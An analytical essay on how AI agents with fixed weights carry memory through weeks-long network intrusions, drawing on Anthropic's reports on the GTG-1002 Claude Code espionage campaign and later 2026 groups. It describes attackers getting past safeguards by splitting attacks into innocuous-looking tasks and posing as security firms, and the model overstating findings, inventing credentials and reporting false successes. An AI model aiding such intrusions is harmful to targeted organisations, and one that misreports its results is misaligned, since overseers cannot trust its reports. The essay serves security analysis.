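# How AI agents with fixed weights keep track of intrusions that last for weeks

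## What an attacker has to remember over weeks, and what a fixed model forgets

A network intrusion begins when someone gains access to an organisation's computers without permission, and it often continues for weeks or months. The intruder explores, collects passwords, moves from machine to machine and copies data, and each step depends on what the intruder found earlier. Since 2025 some attackers have given much of this work to AI agents, programs in which a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) chooses each action and ordinary software carries it out. The model does not learn while it works, so any information it needs from the previous week has to be given to it as text. The amount of information that text can hold, and the errors that get into it, directly affect how long an AI-run intrusion could last.

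### How long intruders stay

Security firms call the time between a break-in and its detection the dwell time. Mandiant, Google Cloud's incident-response business, reports dwell times each year from the cases it investigates. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for cases of cyber espionage and of North Korean IT workers taking remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that attackers install on network appliances where security software cannot run, averaged 393 days.

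The 14-day figure covers only intrusions that Mandiant investigated, so it leaves out break-ins that nobody noticed. It also counts an intrusion as detected when the attacker tells the victim, which happened in 14% of the 2025 cases. In ransomware cases, where criminals lock up or steal data and then demand payment, that share was 44%. A short dwell time in these cases usually means that the attacker had finished. SecurityWeek raised the same objection to the 2023 median of 10 days, which successful ransomware attacks had shortened.

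Reported dwell times also depend heavily on who detects the intruder and whose cases are sampled. CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026) reports that Mandiant's median for 2025 was nine days when the organisation found the intruder itself and 25 when an outsider had to tell it. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) reports a median of three days across 661 cases, but 84% of those came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, and most came from customers whose networks Sophos was already monitoring.

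Dwell time counts quiet days along with busy ones, so it doesn't show how long an attacker needs. An espionage group that holds access for four months may do very little in most weeks. In its report covering 2023, Mandiant noted that its own red teams, staff who attack a client's network with permission to test it, took five to seven days on average to reach their objectives. AI agents can be far quicker. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes one that took credentials from a central server within about 17 minutes.

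These figures also describe intrusions carried out almost entirely by people. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and Sophos' responders could verify only one use of generative AI by an attacker in their caseload, a deepfake video. The medians therefore indicate how long an agent's records would have to stay usable if it were to do what human intruders do, but they are not evidence that an agent can do it.

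### What has to carry over

To resume after a break, an intruder needs to know facts about the target, what access still works, which attempts have failed, and the current plan. These make up the operational state, and they do not all decay in the same way.

Facts about the target cover which machines exist, what software they run, which accounts have which rights and where the valuable data is. There are a great many of these facts, and most look trivial at the time, so a summary tends to leave them out. They also go out of date as administrators patch and retire servers, and nothing in an old note shows that it is no longer true.

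Working access means passwords, session tokens, backdoors and anything else that lets the intruder back in. The defender largely decides when a record of this access goes out of date, so an entry's age is a poor guide to whether it still works. Mandiant advises organisations to rotate all secrets and service-account credentials automatically and to keep access tokens and browser sessions very short-lived. If a company follows that advice, a password in a three-week-old file probably no longer works. Plenty of companies do not, and the same report describes long-lived tokens that often stay valid after the user has logged out. Kutscher adds that BRICKSTORM routinely survives reboots and standard clean-up.

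Failed attempts are probably the easiest part to lose, because they produced no results and a summary is likely to leave them out. An agent with no record of them will repeat them, and each repeat gives the defender another chance to notice. The agent also needs to know why an attempt failed to judge whether it is worth retrying. A login that failed because the account no longer exists will keep failing, but one that failed because a server was down for maintenance may succeed the next day.

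The plan consists of the goal, the next step and the reasons for choosing that step over others. It depends on the other three parts, so errors in them lead to errors in the plan. The circumstances behind the plan can also change, and a later session that reads the instruction may have no way to check whether they still hold.

Human groups have to pass this knowledge on too, since people change shifts and criminal groups specialise. Often one group breaks in and another carries out the extortion. Kutscher reports that the median time between the first break-in and the handoff to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group used to sell its access on underground markets. Increasingly, it works with a known partner and installs that partner's preferred malware or tunnels during the initial infection, so the second group can start at any time.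 In 2025, 30% of Mandiant's ransomware cases began with a prior compromise of this kind, twice the share of the year before.

In a 22-second handoff, the first group passes on working access. It has seen almost nothing of the network by then, so it has few facts and hardly any failures to report. A handoff in the tenth week of an espionage operation would have to include much more, and the fall in the median doesn't show how well people manage that.

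Defenders also lose track of things, for a similar reason. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. In an average BRICKSTORM case, the record of how the intruder got in would have been gone for about 300 days by the time anyone looked for it. Sophos found firewalls that kept logs for seven days by default, or in some cases 24 hours.

### Weights, window and record

A language model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text. Training sets the weights, and they are called fixed because ordinary use doesn't change them. An agent that spent all of Monday exploring a network has the same weights on Tuesday morning as it had on Sunday.

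The other place information can sit is the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once. It holds the instructions, the commands the agent has issued and their output. Engineers measure its size in tokens, pieces of text usually a little shorter than a word, and about 1 million tokens is a reasonable figure for a leading model.

Something like learning happens inside the context window. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes drafting essays with a model whose first few paragraphs were bad. After Patel rewrote one and showed it the result, its next suggestions improved, but the improvement was gone by the end of the session. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but can't form new ones. The model's weights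 hold a great deal and its window holds hundreds of pages, but nothing in the window is saved to the weights.

Developers mostly do not remedy this forgetting by continuing to train the model on its own experience. *Prosaic Continual Learning* gives two reasons. Updating the weights during use usually either causes catastrophic forgetting, in which new material overwrites older abilities, or allows only a very small update because a day's work yields so little useful data.

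The harness, the software that gives the model tools and text, also selects what to carry forward. One method is compaction. When a session nears the limit of the window, the harness replaces the older part with a shorter version, often a summary written by the model itself. The other method is an external record, such as files, a database or a shared store, that the agent can read and add to. Compaction keeps the gist in the window but loses detail. An external record can keep that detail, but the agent can't use it until the right entry is brought back into the window. Attackers have already relied on such records, including the group that ran an espionage campaign through Anthropic's Claude Code in 2025.

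### Two illustrations: how much text, and how much survives

The numbers in this part are round ones chosen for illustration. They do not describe any actual intrusion.

Suppose an agent takes 4,000 actions a day, and each action and its output take up 1,000 tokens. That makes 4 million tokens a day, enough to fill a 1-million-token window every six hours. The agent would produce 56 million tokens over the median dwell time of 14 days, and 488 million over 122 days. Even an agent that takes only 100 actions a day would outgrow the window, with 1.4 million tokens after 14 days and 12.2 million after 122.

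The history is much bigger than the operational state, though. If the intruder needed 5,000 facts at 50 tokens each, they would take up 250,000 tokens, a quarter of the window. Human intruders don't remember every line of output either. The hard part is choosing those 5,000 facts before it is clear which ones will matter.

Larger context windows would make the choice easier. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* puts the growth in context lengths at 30 times a year, and at that pace a window of 1 million tokens would reach 56 million in a little over a year. Patel described a slowdown when he interviewed Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He said context lengths grew from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023, then stayed in roughly the same range for two years. He also said users report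 that models get worse at considering very long inputs. Amodei called longer contexts an engineering problem and attributed some of the deterioration to training models on short contexts and then running them on longer ones.

The second calculation estimates how much survives compaction. An agent that fills its window every six hours will compact about 56 times in two weeks, rounded here to 60. If each summary keeps a share *r* of the facts in the previous one, every fact is equally likely to be kept each time, and the harness discards the old text, then the share of first-day facts that survive *n* summaries is *rⁿ*.

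| Share kept by each summary | Left after 10 summaries | Left after 60 | Left after 488 (122 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 55% | under 1% |
| 95% | 60% | 5% | practically none |

If each summary keeps 99% of the facts it is given, an agent that summarizes 60 times in two weeks loses nearly half of what it found on the first day. To keep 90% of those facts, each summary would have to retain about 99.8%. The agent keeps more of its later discoveries because they pass through fewer summaries. If it finds facts at an even pace, it ends the two weeks with about 75% of all of them when each summary keeps 99%, and about 30% when each keeps 95%.

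The assumption of equal, independent chances is certainly wrong in detail. A model that puts an administrator's password into one summary will probably put it into the next, but it may drop an odd remark about a backup schedule the first time. Losses would therefore come early and then level off, and prominent facts would last much longer than the formula suggests. But the formula counts only facts that disappear. A summary can also attach a password to the wrong machine, and every later summary may then copy the mistake.

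The losses compound because each summary is written only from the previous one. If the harness keeps the original log, each new summary can be written from the log instead. A fact omitted from the tenth summary can then still appear in the eleventh, and if each summary keeps 99% of the facts in its source, the sixtieth lacks 1% of them, as the first did.

By the end of two weeks the log is 56 windows long, and rereading all of it at every compaction would have taken some 1.6 billion tokens. Cost alone would not rule that out. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports spending just over $2,500 on more than 10 billion tokens to test AI systems for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses). At that rate, 1.6 billion tokens would cost about $400. More commonly, an agent searches the log for what it needs, but it can miss a fact that is there because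 nothing in the window prompts it to look. The log also does nothing about stale entries, so an expired password stays in it just as a valid one does.

### Whether notes can stand in for learning on the job

A file works well for facts such as network addresses, which lose nothing by being written down, but less well for skills. Patel gives the example of a child learning the saxophone by blowing, listening and adjusting. If each student instead had to leave at the first mistake, and the teacher wrote detailed instructions for the next student, who had never held the instrument, none of them would learn to play, however good the instructions became. Patel thinks users of language models are in the teacher's position.

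Models with fixed weights lack what researchers call continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skill during use. Patel calls this a "huge huge problem", arguing that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. A model with fixed weights instead starts each session with the abilities it had at the end of training. On this view, a text summary is a brittle way to preserve such experience. When Patel was programming with Claude Code, it would undo an optimisation they had worked hard on because the summary left out why they had made it.

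Patel is writing about office work, but the argument applies fairly well to intrusions too. Someone who has spent three months inside a company's network develops a feel for what is normal there, how the staff work and which anomalies are worth investigating. Little of this is written down. An agent that restarts from notes would have more to read on day 100 than on day 1, but it would still lack this feel for the network. If long operations depend on it, better record-keeping will not solve the problem.

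According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel about the problem on Patel's podcast. In a follow-up essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel emphasised skills that are specific to one workplace. For example, a biologist who judges whether a dot on a slide is a certain kind of cell is used to the way one particular lab prepares its slides, and building a separate training programme for every such task would not be worthwhile. Patel expected early versions of continual learning within a year, and thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten.

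The best reply is the one Amodei gave in the February interview. Training gives a model far broader knowledge than any person has, and the model does not have to relearn it for each job. It can also learn within its context window, which Amodei described as a somewhat weaker and shorter-lived version of how people learn at work. A person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens. Amodei thought the two together might be enough for most of what people expect from very capable AI, though he allowed that there could be gaps. He pointed to coding agents, whose users seldom complain that the model has not spent a year at the company.

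Patel objected that programming is a special case, because the codebase acts as an external memory that most jobs lack. Amodei replied that if a model can read the codebase and start work, reading has given it what a new employee would need months to learn. His evidence came largely from engineers at Anthropic, which sells the product, and Patel cited a study in which experienced developers felt faster with AI tools but were actually slower. Still, the exchange points to the important question for an intrusion, which is how closely the target network resembles a codebase.

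An agent that has lost its notes can read much of the network again, and commands and their output are text, the kind of material Patel expects to survive summarising best. But unlike a codebase, which is controlled by the people who work on it, the network belongs to the defender, who can change it without notice, and rereading it risks detection. The agent also can't recover its failed attempts or its plan from the network, so it depends on its own record for those.

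Others go further than Amodei. *Prosaic Continual Learning* holds that context plus written memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, though it was written without a thorough search of the literature. *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* argues that the ability Patel describes does not matter for the path AI progress is on. A reader's comment under Patel's December essay suggests that an agent with enough varied training could work out a new situation as it goes and leave notes to itself in files. The comment adds that thousands of copies could pool their experience for later training, except in cases like war, since nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. Intrusion falls somewhere between these cases. Attackers can try the same methods on many networks, so general skill can build up across targets and reach later models through training, but knowledge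 peculiar to one company's network has to come from that network.

The sceptical argument therefore looks strongest where success depends on a feel for one particular place, and weak where a trained model mostly needs to know what it has already found and tried. Peng and colleagues offer some evidence on the second kind of work. They compared 13 open-source penetration-testing systems on the same challenges with the same underlying model, DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2, so the differences in score came from the harness and not from the weights. How the systems handled memory was one of the main factors. On long chains of steps, they conclude, success depends on how well a system compresses its context, and on whether it records the critical state correctly, retains it and keeps using it in later decisions. The challenges were self-contained exercises, very different from holding a company's network for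 four months. Even so, eight of the 13 systems at some point reported a flag, the string of text that proves a challenge solved, that they had not found. Perfect storage would preserve such an error, because the entry is already wrong when the system writes it.

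## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation run through Claude Code, its tool that lets a Claude model write and run programs. Anthropic calls the group behind it GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms a handful of break-ins and estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work: scanning, breaking in, collecting passwords and sorting the stolen data.

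Anthropic based that estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. It covers only the running of the attacks and leaves out the work people had already done to build the software that directed the model. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building this software was the hardest part of the whole system (*China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). Logan Graham, who heads the company's Frontier Red Team, told Congress in December 2025 that the model did the work of a ten-person team under one human operator, though he called this estimate preliminary (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

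### Where the campaign kept its records

An operator began each attack by entering a target. The group's software then divided the work into small tasks and passed them to separate instances of Claude, spread over many accounts. Each task looked harmless by itself, which helped hide the purpose of the attack. Because the work was split up, probably no single context window held the whole operation, so something outside the model had to connect the tasks.

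According to Anthropic, the software tracked how far each attack had got, moved it from one stage to the next and combined results from many sessions. Throughout, the model kept structured notes on the services it found, the credentials it collected, the data it took, the techniques it used and the progress of the attack. People made the main decisions. They approved the step from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials to reach further machines, and the choice of data to take and keep. In the blog post that accompanied the report, Anthropic says there were perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign.

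The report also says that Claude itself maintained context between sessions. A model with fixed weights can't do that, so the claim only makes sense if the software put the notes, or a summary of them, back into each new session. Anthropic does not explain how the software chose what to put back. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, says the group maintained its state across sessions on dedicated servers, but that entry relies on Anthropic's account, so it is not independent evidence.

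The notes covered facts about the target and working access well. Failed attempts are missing from Anthropic's list, although a full account of an attack's progress might include them. There would have been plenty to record, since most of the roughly 30 intrusions failed. The software tracked the current stage of the plan, while the operators chose the targets and decided when to proceed. The operators could remember their own reasons without relying on a summary, and to that extent the campaign avoided the memory problem by keeping people involved.

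### Days, then a handoff

The notes let the group resume an attack after an interruption, and let one operator take over from another. Anthropic reports that context lasted across sessions "spanning multiple days" and that nobody had to reconstruct the progress by hand. The group may well have used the notes to resume work after a weekend. Klein told CyberScoop that it mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. An attack that paused at six on a Friday and resumed at nine on Monday would have been idle for 63 hours.

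Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity, and the company banned the accounts it found over the following ten days. An attack that spanned this whole period would have lasted about 24 days, about a fifth of Mandiant's 122-day median for espionage and North Korean IT-worker cases. Anthropic does not claim that the attack on any single target lasted close to that long.

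A network changes little over a few days, so the campaign is weak evidence about stale entries. Anthropic describes the resumptions as seamless but doesn't report how often a new session repeated old work or missed something an earlier session had found.

Anthropic found evidence suggesting that the group passed lasting access to additional teams for sustained operations once the first intrusions had met their intelligence goals. Unlike the 22-second handoffs between criminal groups, this one came after the intruder had mapped networks and collected credentials. It is unknown whether the new teams received the notes, found them useful or gave them to another model. Anthropic does not describe these later operations, which might have tested how useful such notes are over weeks.

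### False entries

Those notes could be unreliable because the model frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Graham testified that it also sometimes reported success after failing. An invented password was never valid, so checking the age of entries, which can help identify stale ones, would not reveal it.

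Such an entry does more harm in a lasting record because later sessions lack the output that contradicts it. For example, a model might report a working administrator password when the login had failed. During that session, the output of the failed login is still in the context window, near the false claim, and the model may notice the conflict. If the session ends and nothing is saved, the mistake is gone. But if the password goes into the notes, it looks the same as a tested password in the next session, and the model may plan several steps around it. When the login fails, the model may infer that the defenders have changed the password, and write that down too. This second false entry suggests that someone has noticed the intrusion, and it remains even if the first is deleted.

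Anthropic does not report whether any invented credential followed this path. The evidence for the mechanism comes from experiments outside security. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 144 conversations and replaced one of the model's answers in each with a correct or a wrong version, keeping the wording of the two versions otherwise as similar as possible. They could then let the error reach only the model's stored memory, only the user's next question, or both. Errors generally faded over the conversation, but those that entered through memory lasted longer. Some stayed in memory after they stopped appearing in ordinary answers. Repairing the memory removed 70.2% of the remaining error, compared with 27.5% for repairing the questions and 98.3% for repairing both. The experiment used small, 7-billion-parameter models in ordinary conversation, so the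 percentages are unlikely to apply to an agent inside a network.

The damage a false entry does also depends on what else the agent can consult. *MemDoctor* (2026) tested this by planting wrong values in the memory of an agent that works with text and images. The failure rate rose by 43 percentage points overall. It rose by 68 points when the agent had no other evidence for the answer, but by only 10 when other records or saved images still supported the right answer. Of the wrong answers, 97% cited the altered record.

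An intruder can check a password in its notes by trying to log in, though each failed login may alert the defender. A false note about why something failed last week is much harder to check, because the conditions at the time may no longer exist. So I expect invented explanations to last longer than invented passwords, but neither Anthropic nor these experiments tested this.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, study the next step, in which an agent acts on a mistaken lesson and then draws new lessons from the results. They call this error reproduction, and point out that deleting the original lesson doesn't remove the later actions or the lessons drawn from them. Llama-4-Scout succeeded on 29.3% of simulated household tasks with a basic agent, but on only 7.2% with ExpeL, a method that stores lessons from earlier tasks. ExpeL raised another model, Qwen3-Coder-Next,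 from 70.4% to 88.0% on the same tasks, so stored lessons can help a great deal when they are sound. Wang and colleagues found associations between old and new lessons that are consistent with error reproduction but don't prove it.

A record can harm an agent's performance even if it gets no new entries. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes a driving agent that retrieves earlier drives as examples. The agent performed well with a fixed set of correct examples, but its performance fell rapidly within 500 runs when the researchers added noise to that set.

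### What the checking cost

GTG-1002 had people review Claude's results to catch false ones. In an example Klein gave CyberScoop, Claude searched for a target's systems and returned a list, which a person looked at before Claude tested those systems for weaknesses. Anthropic writes that the operators had to validate all claimed results carefully, and calls the model's unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

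In one worked example in the report, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, the model spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes on review. In both, the operator accounted for at most about a seventh of the total time.

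Those times seem too short for the operators to have validated everything carefully. The model catalogued hundreds of services and endpoints on some targets, and nobody can recheck that many in ten minutes. Anthropic's figures are not enough to tell whether the operators checked selectively, in which case some false entries probably got through, or did further checking that the examples leave out, in which case the work was less automatic than it looks.

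Review also limits when the agent can work. It can run all night, but only until it reaches a step that needs approval, and then it has to wait for a reviewer. The group's office hours are consistent with this kind of waiting, although the operators may simply have switched the agent on in the morning and off in the evening. In an operation lasting months, the notes would grow and someone would have to verify more of them, unless the agent became better at checking its own entries.

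### The critics and the replies

Many security researchers found the report hard to use or to believe. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as domain names and file fingerprints that other organisations can use to check their own networks. He added that the attackers used off-the-shelf techniques that existing products already detect. The Stack quotes a specialist who writes as djnn and made the same complaint more rudely, listing what a threat report normally contains and noting that little in this one could be verified. The Stack contrasts the report with the work of the security firm Volexity, which had published indicators a month earlier when it reported that another suspected Chinese group was using language models.

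Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. Graham later told Congress that these partners included other leading AI developers. This sharing answers the criticism that nobody could act on the findings, but the public still cannot check them.

Other critics doubted the model's autonomy. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could get models to do what nobody else could. Anthropic says the operators posed as staff of legitimate security firms and gave the model tasks that looked innocent in isolation. This explains why the model cooperated, but not how reliably it then worked. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using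 dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence.

Some also doubted that a Chinese state group was responsible. SC Media noted that Anthropic had not explained how it identified the group and that no government agency had publicly corroborated the attribution. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would choose a closely monitored American model over a private one, and suggested that the group wanted attention. Graham answered that the group used Claude because American models were the most advanced. He also gave Congress some of the evidence for the attribution, including the network the group used to hide its location, its choice of targets and its observance of Chinese holidays.

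Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders still didn't know where the model had gone wrong, how often people had to step in or how reliable its output was. Without that information, nobody can say what share of the notes was false or how many false entries the operators caught.

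Anthropic also corrected the peak speed in its own blog post, changing it after a day from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. Rob T. Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* still repeated the first version after the December hearing.

Later work by Anthropic staff partly supports Beaumont. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100 on their own risk scale, yet it used 30 catalogued techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors. They attribute its higher score to the software around the model, which let it chain those ordinary techniques together. Only 54 of the 832 actors used a model to move between machines inside a network, work for which a long-lived record would matter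 most. By September 2026, however, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of actor the company investigated.

### What a model provider can see

Almost everything public about the campaign comes from Anthropic, whose model the attackers used. An agent's instructions, its commands and the output it reads all pass through the model as text, so a provider such as Anthropic can observe an attack in detail while it is happening and compare activity against many targets at once. Lee stresses that the provider can also see the opening stages, which take place in systems the target does not monitor. This is true of researching a weakness or writing attack code, but scanning sends traffic to the target, whose own logs may show it.

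The text's purpose is not obvious from reading it. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the group hid where its traffic came from and split the attack into parts that looked benign on their own. Security staff also have good reasons to ask models to find weaknesses. Automated detection eventually prompted a human investigation, but by then up to two weeks of confirmed attacks had passed.

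Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how Claude was used. It could not see what the operators did by hand or with another company's model, and it could learn about their software only from the requests that reached Claude and from what its investigators found elsewhere. A provider also cannot tell from its own logs whether a password that worked in September still worked in November, though the target could if it knew which password to look for.

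A ban cuts off the attackers' access to the model but does not erase notes stored on their own machines. Those notes are ordinary text, which a person or a different model can read. Anthropic's bans therefore show when the group lost those Claude accounts, but not whether it could still continue its work in any of the networks it had entered.

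## The 2026 campaigns that saved their records between sessions

As far as anyone outside Anthropic knows, GTG-1002's notes had to last only a few days. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes longer campaigns, which the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In at least one of them, the attackers saved their operational state so that a new session could continue where an earlier one had ended.

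Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual. Most of the banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied had used a model to prepare attacks, but the use of models inside networks was growing. In the second half of their study year, which ended in March 2026, they counted 8.9% more instances of models helping to find a network's accounts than in the first half, and 6.2% more instances of automated data theft.

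The table compares four of the groups in Anthropic's report. The dates for GTG-20006 come from Microsoft (2026), whose researchers investigated the same activity.

| Group | How long it lasted | What carried over | Who or what corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking espionage group | No dates given; one research workflow ran for at least a month | Target lists, credentials, state of each engagement, standing instructions | Tests in the group's own lab; people during intrusions |
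| GTG-20006, Russian espionage actor | February to at least late July 2026 | Written instructions, access to accounts | People, who rewrote the instructions |
| GTG-50029, lone hacktivist | One month | Tools and stolen data; no notes on progress described | Agents that vetted findings |
| GTG-50014, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Some breaches took hours; one stolen key worked for about three weeks | Stolen credentials and data | Tests of credentials before use or sale |

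Anthropic doesn't mention lost or contradictory state in any of the four cases, but there may have been some. The company wrote the report to help others recognise and block attackers, and reporting that an agent had noted down a password wrongly would do little to help with that. Less than a year earlier, it had found that Claude frequently overstated its findings, and it doesn't claim that the models of 2026 had stopped doing so. Several of the groups also built checks into their workflows, which suggests that their agents sometimes made mistakes.

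### What GTG-10007 saved

GTG-10007 is Anthropic's name for a group of Chinese-speaking operators who probably live in Changsha, in Hunan province. They targeted roughly 50 organisations, including schools, retailers, energy companies and government agencies. They took student data in bulk from an education-technology company, got into a retailer's production systems and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* attributes the operation to two undergraduates. Anthropic identifies two of the operators as undergraduates but describes a team running several lines of work at once, which would have more information to pass between its members than two people would.

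Anthropic writes that the operation maintained "persistent campaign memory". The group saved its target lists, stolen credentials, standing instructions and the state of its work on each target, so a new session could resume in the middle of a campaign.

GTG-10007's records cover more of the operational state than GTG-1002's notes seem to have covered. GTG-1002's operators kept much of the plan in their heads in 2025, while GTG-10007 put at least part of its plan in writing. Failed attempts are again missing from Anthropic's list, though the state of an engagement might include them.

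A stolen password stops working when the victim changes it, but standing instructions stay the same until their author rewrites them, even if they have become bad advice. Some of the influence campaigns in the same report relied for a long time on such instructions, which didn't depend on someone else's network staying the same. One operator's master file gave Claude the same mission in hundreds of sessions. In another campaign, propagandists kept memory files of approved sources and banned words, and the agent could produce content without a person directing each session.

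The saved state also tracked a campaign, which doesn't necessarily involve a long intrusion into any one network. Anthropic gives no start or end date for GTG-10007's operation and no length for any of its intrusions. A list of 50 targets can stay useful for six months even if the group never spends more than a day inside any of them. Nothing Anthropic has published indicates that the saved state ever had to support weeks of work in a single network.

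### What ran while the operators were away

Thirteen agents collected documents on a schedule without human involvement. They downloaded publicly accessible material, such as US military contract postings, and another program summarised and scored it for people to read. This kind of collection needs little memory, because the agents need only a record of where to look and what they already have, and downloading the same document twice does little harm.

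The group's vulnerability research also continued while its owners were away. Agents examined security products and network equipment for flaws, using a knowledge base that grew over time. In one month, one workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the manufacturer. This is the report's closest example of an agent building on its own notes for weeks.

The conditions were favourable, though. The group tested suspected flaws on copies of the products in its own lab, so a wrong idea could fail without alerting anybody. The copies also stayed the same unless the group changed them. In both respects, the work was much more like programming than like staying inside a company's network. Programming was the example Amodei used to argue that a model can manage without long experience. Anthropic doesn't say whether the knowledge base included ideas that had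 already failed.

Reconnaissance ran continuously too. Agents looked for organisations' internet-facing systems and compared them with known weaknesses. The findings went into a project memory and expanded the set of targets for the next sweep. Mistakes could spread in the way Wang and colleagues call error reproduction. If an agent attributed a server to the wrong organisation, the next sweep might add the wrong targets, and its results would go into the same memory. But such errors would mostly just waste scanning, so the group could probably tolerate many of them.

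People were more involved in the break-ins themselves. According to Anthropic, the operators spent their time mainly on developing the workflows, reading the output and taking part in intrusions. They joined an intrusion once the automated workflows had opened a way in, or once the group had gained access through weak or stolen credentials. The AI then explored the internal network and collected more credentials, with an operator involved.

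Anthropic adds that the group did hands-on work only against victims in China, although its automated workflows operated worldwide. It gives the intrusion at the Southeast Asian agency a single sentence and doesn't explain how the records taken there fit with this. Perhaps agents took them largely by themselves, or perhaps "hands-on" means something narrower than it appears to. If agents did it alone, this would be one of the more interesting intrusions in the report for the question of memory.

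### GTG-20006 and its written instructions

GTG-20006 is a Russian espionage actor that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole email from at least eight.

The length of this campaign is easier to establish because Microsoft has reported on it as well as Anthropic. Microsoft dates the group's AI-supported operations from February 2026 and a campaign against travellers through hotel Wi-Fi from early May. On 31 July it described the intrusions as ongoing, so the AI-supported operations had lasted at least five months by then. That is longer than Mandiant's 122-day median, but the comparison is loose because the median measures time inside one victim's network, while Microsoft's dates cover a series of operations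 against many victims.

The group automated much of its work with Claude Code skills, which are saved written instructions that the model can load for a particular kind of task. Anthropic writes that in the search for new victims, the human operator stepped in mainly to refine these skills. GTG-10007's memory recorded the group's findings and progress, whereas a skill records how to do something. A skill can therefore be reused against the next victim, and it remains valid when one company resets its passwords.

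GTG-20006's operator played roughly the same role as the teacher in Patel's saxophone example, except that the written instructions apparently worked well enough for the group to keep using them. The operator still did much of the learning, and had to notice when a workflow was performing badly and work out what to change. Anthropic doesn't report how often this happened, or whether a revision ever made a workflow worse.

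The group also had scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage without human involvement. Renewing a token keeps the record of that access current, and ordinary software can do it without a language model. Short token lifetimes also protect less when the intruder can keep renewing the tokens. To end the intruder's access, the victim has to revoke the access itself, after which the next renewal should fail.

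Anthropic's account leaves it somewhat unclear how much of the work people did. Anthropic emphasises automation in the case study, but in the closing discussion it cites GTG-20006 as its example of an actor who made each targeting decision personally. Both descriptions may be right if the operator chose the victims and left the routine upkeep to software.

### A month, three weeks and a few hours

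In the spring of 2026, one French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for political reasons), whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50029, attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The month-long campaign ran entirely on stolen API keys, which let software use a model and charge the use to a customer's account. The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, about one every two days.

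Anthropic describes no saved notes on the state of these intrusions, but the hacktivist built tools that lasted beyond a single session, compiled a large searchable collection of stolen records, and left ways back into some of the victims' systems. One person could probably remember the outline of 14 break-ins over a month, so written notes may not have mattered much. Subagents did some of the checking automatically by vetting findings from different AI models, which can catch one model's mistake but may miss a mistake that several models share.

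GTG-50014 worked faster. The name covers suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. At one enterprise software company, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another case, they used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. At the illustrative rate from earlier, three hours of work fills half of a 1-million-token window, so an agent would not need to summarise its work. A longer operation collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work. At that rate, a single agent would have filled its window five times, but the affiliates may have split the job among several agents.

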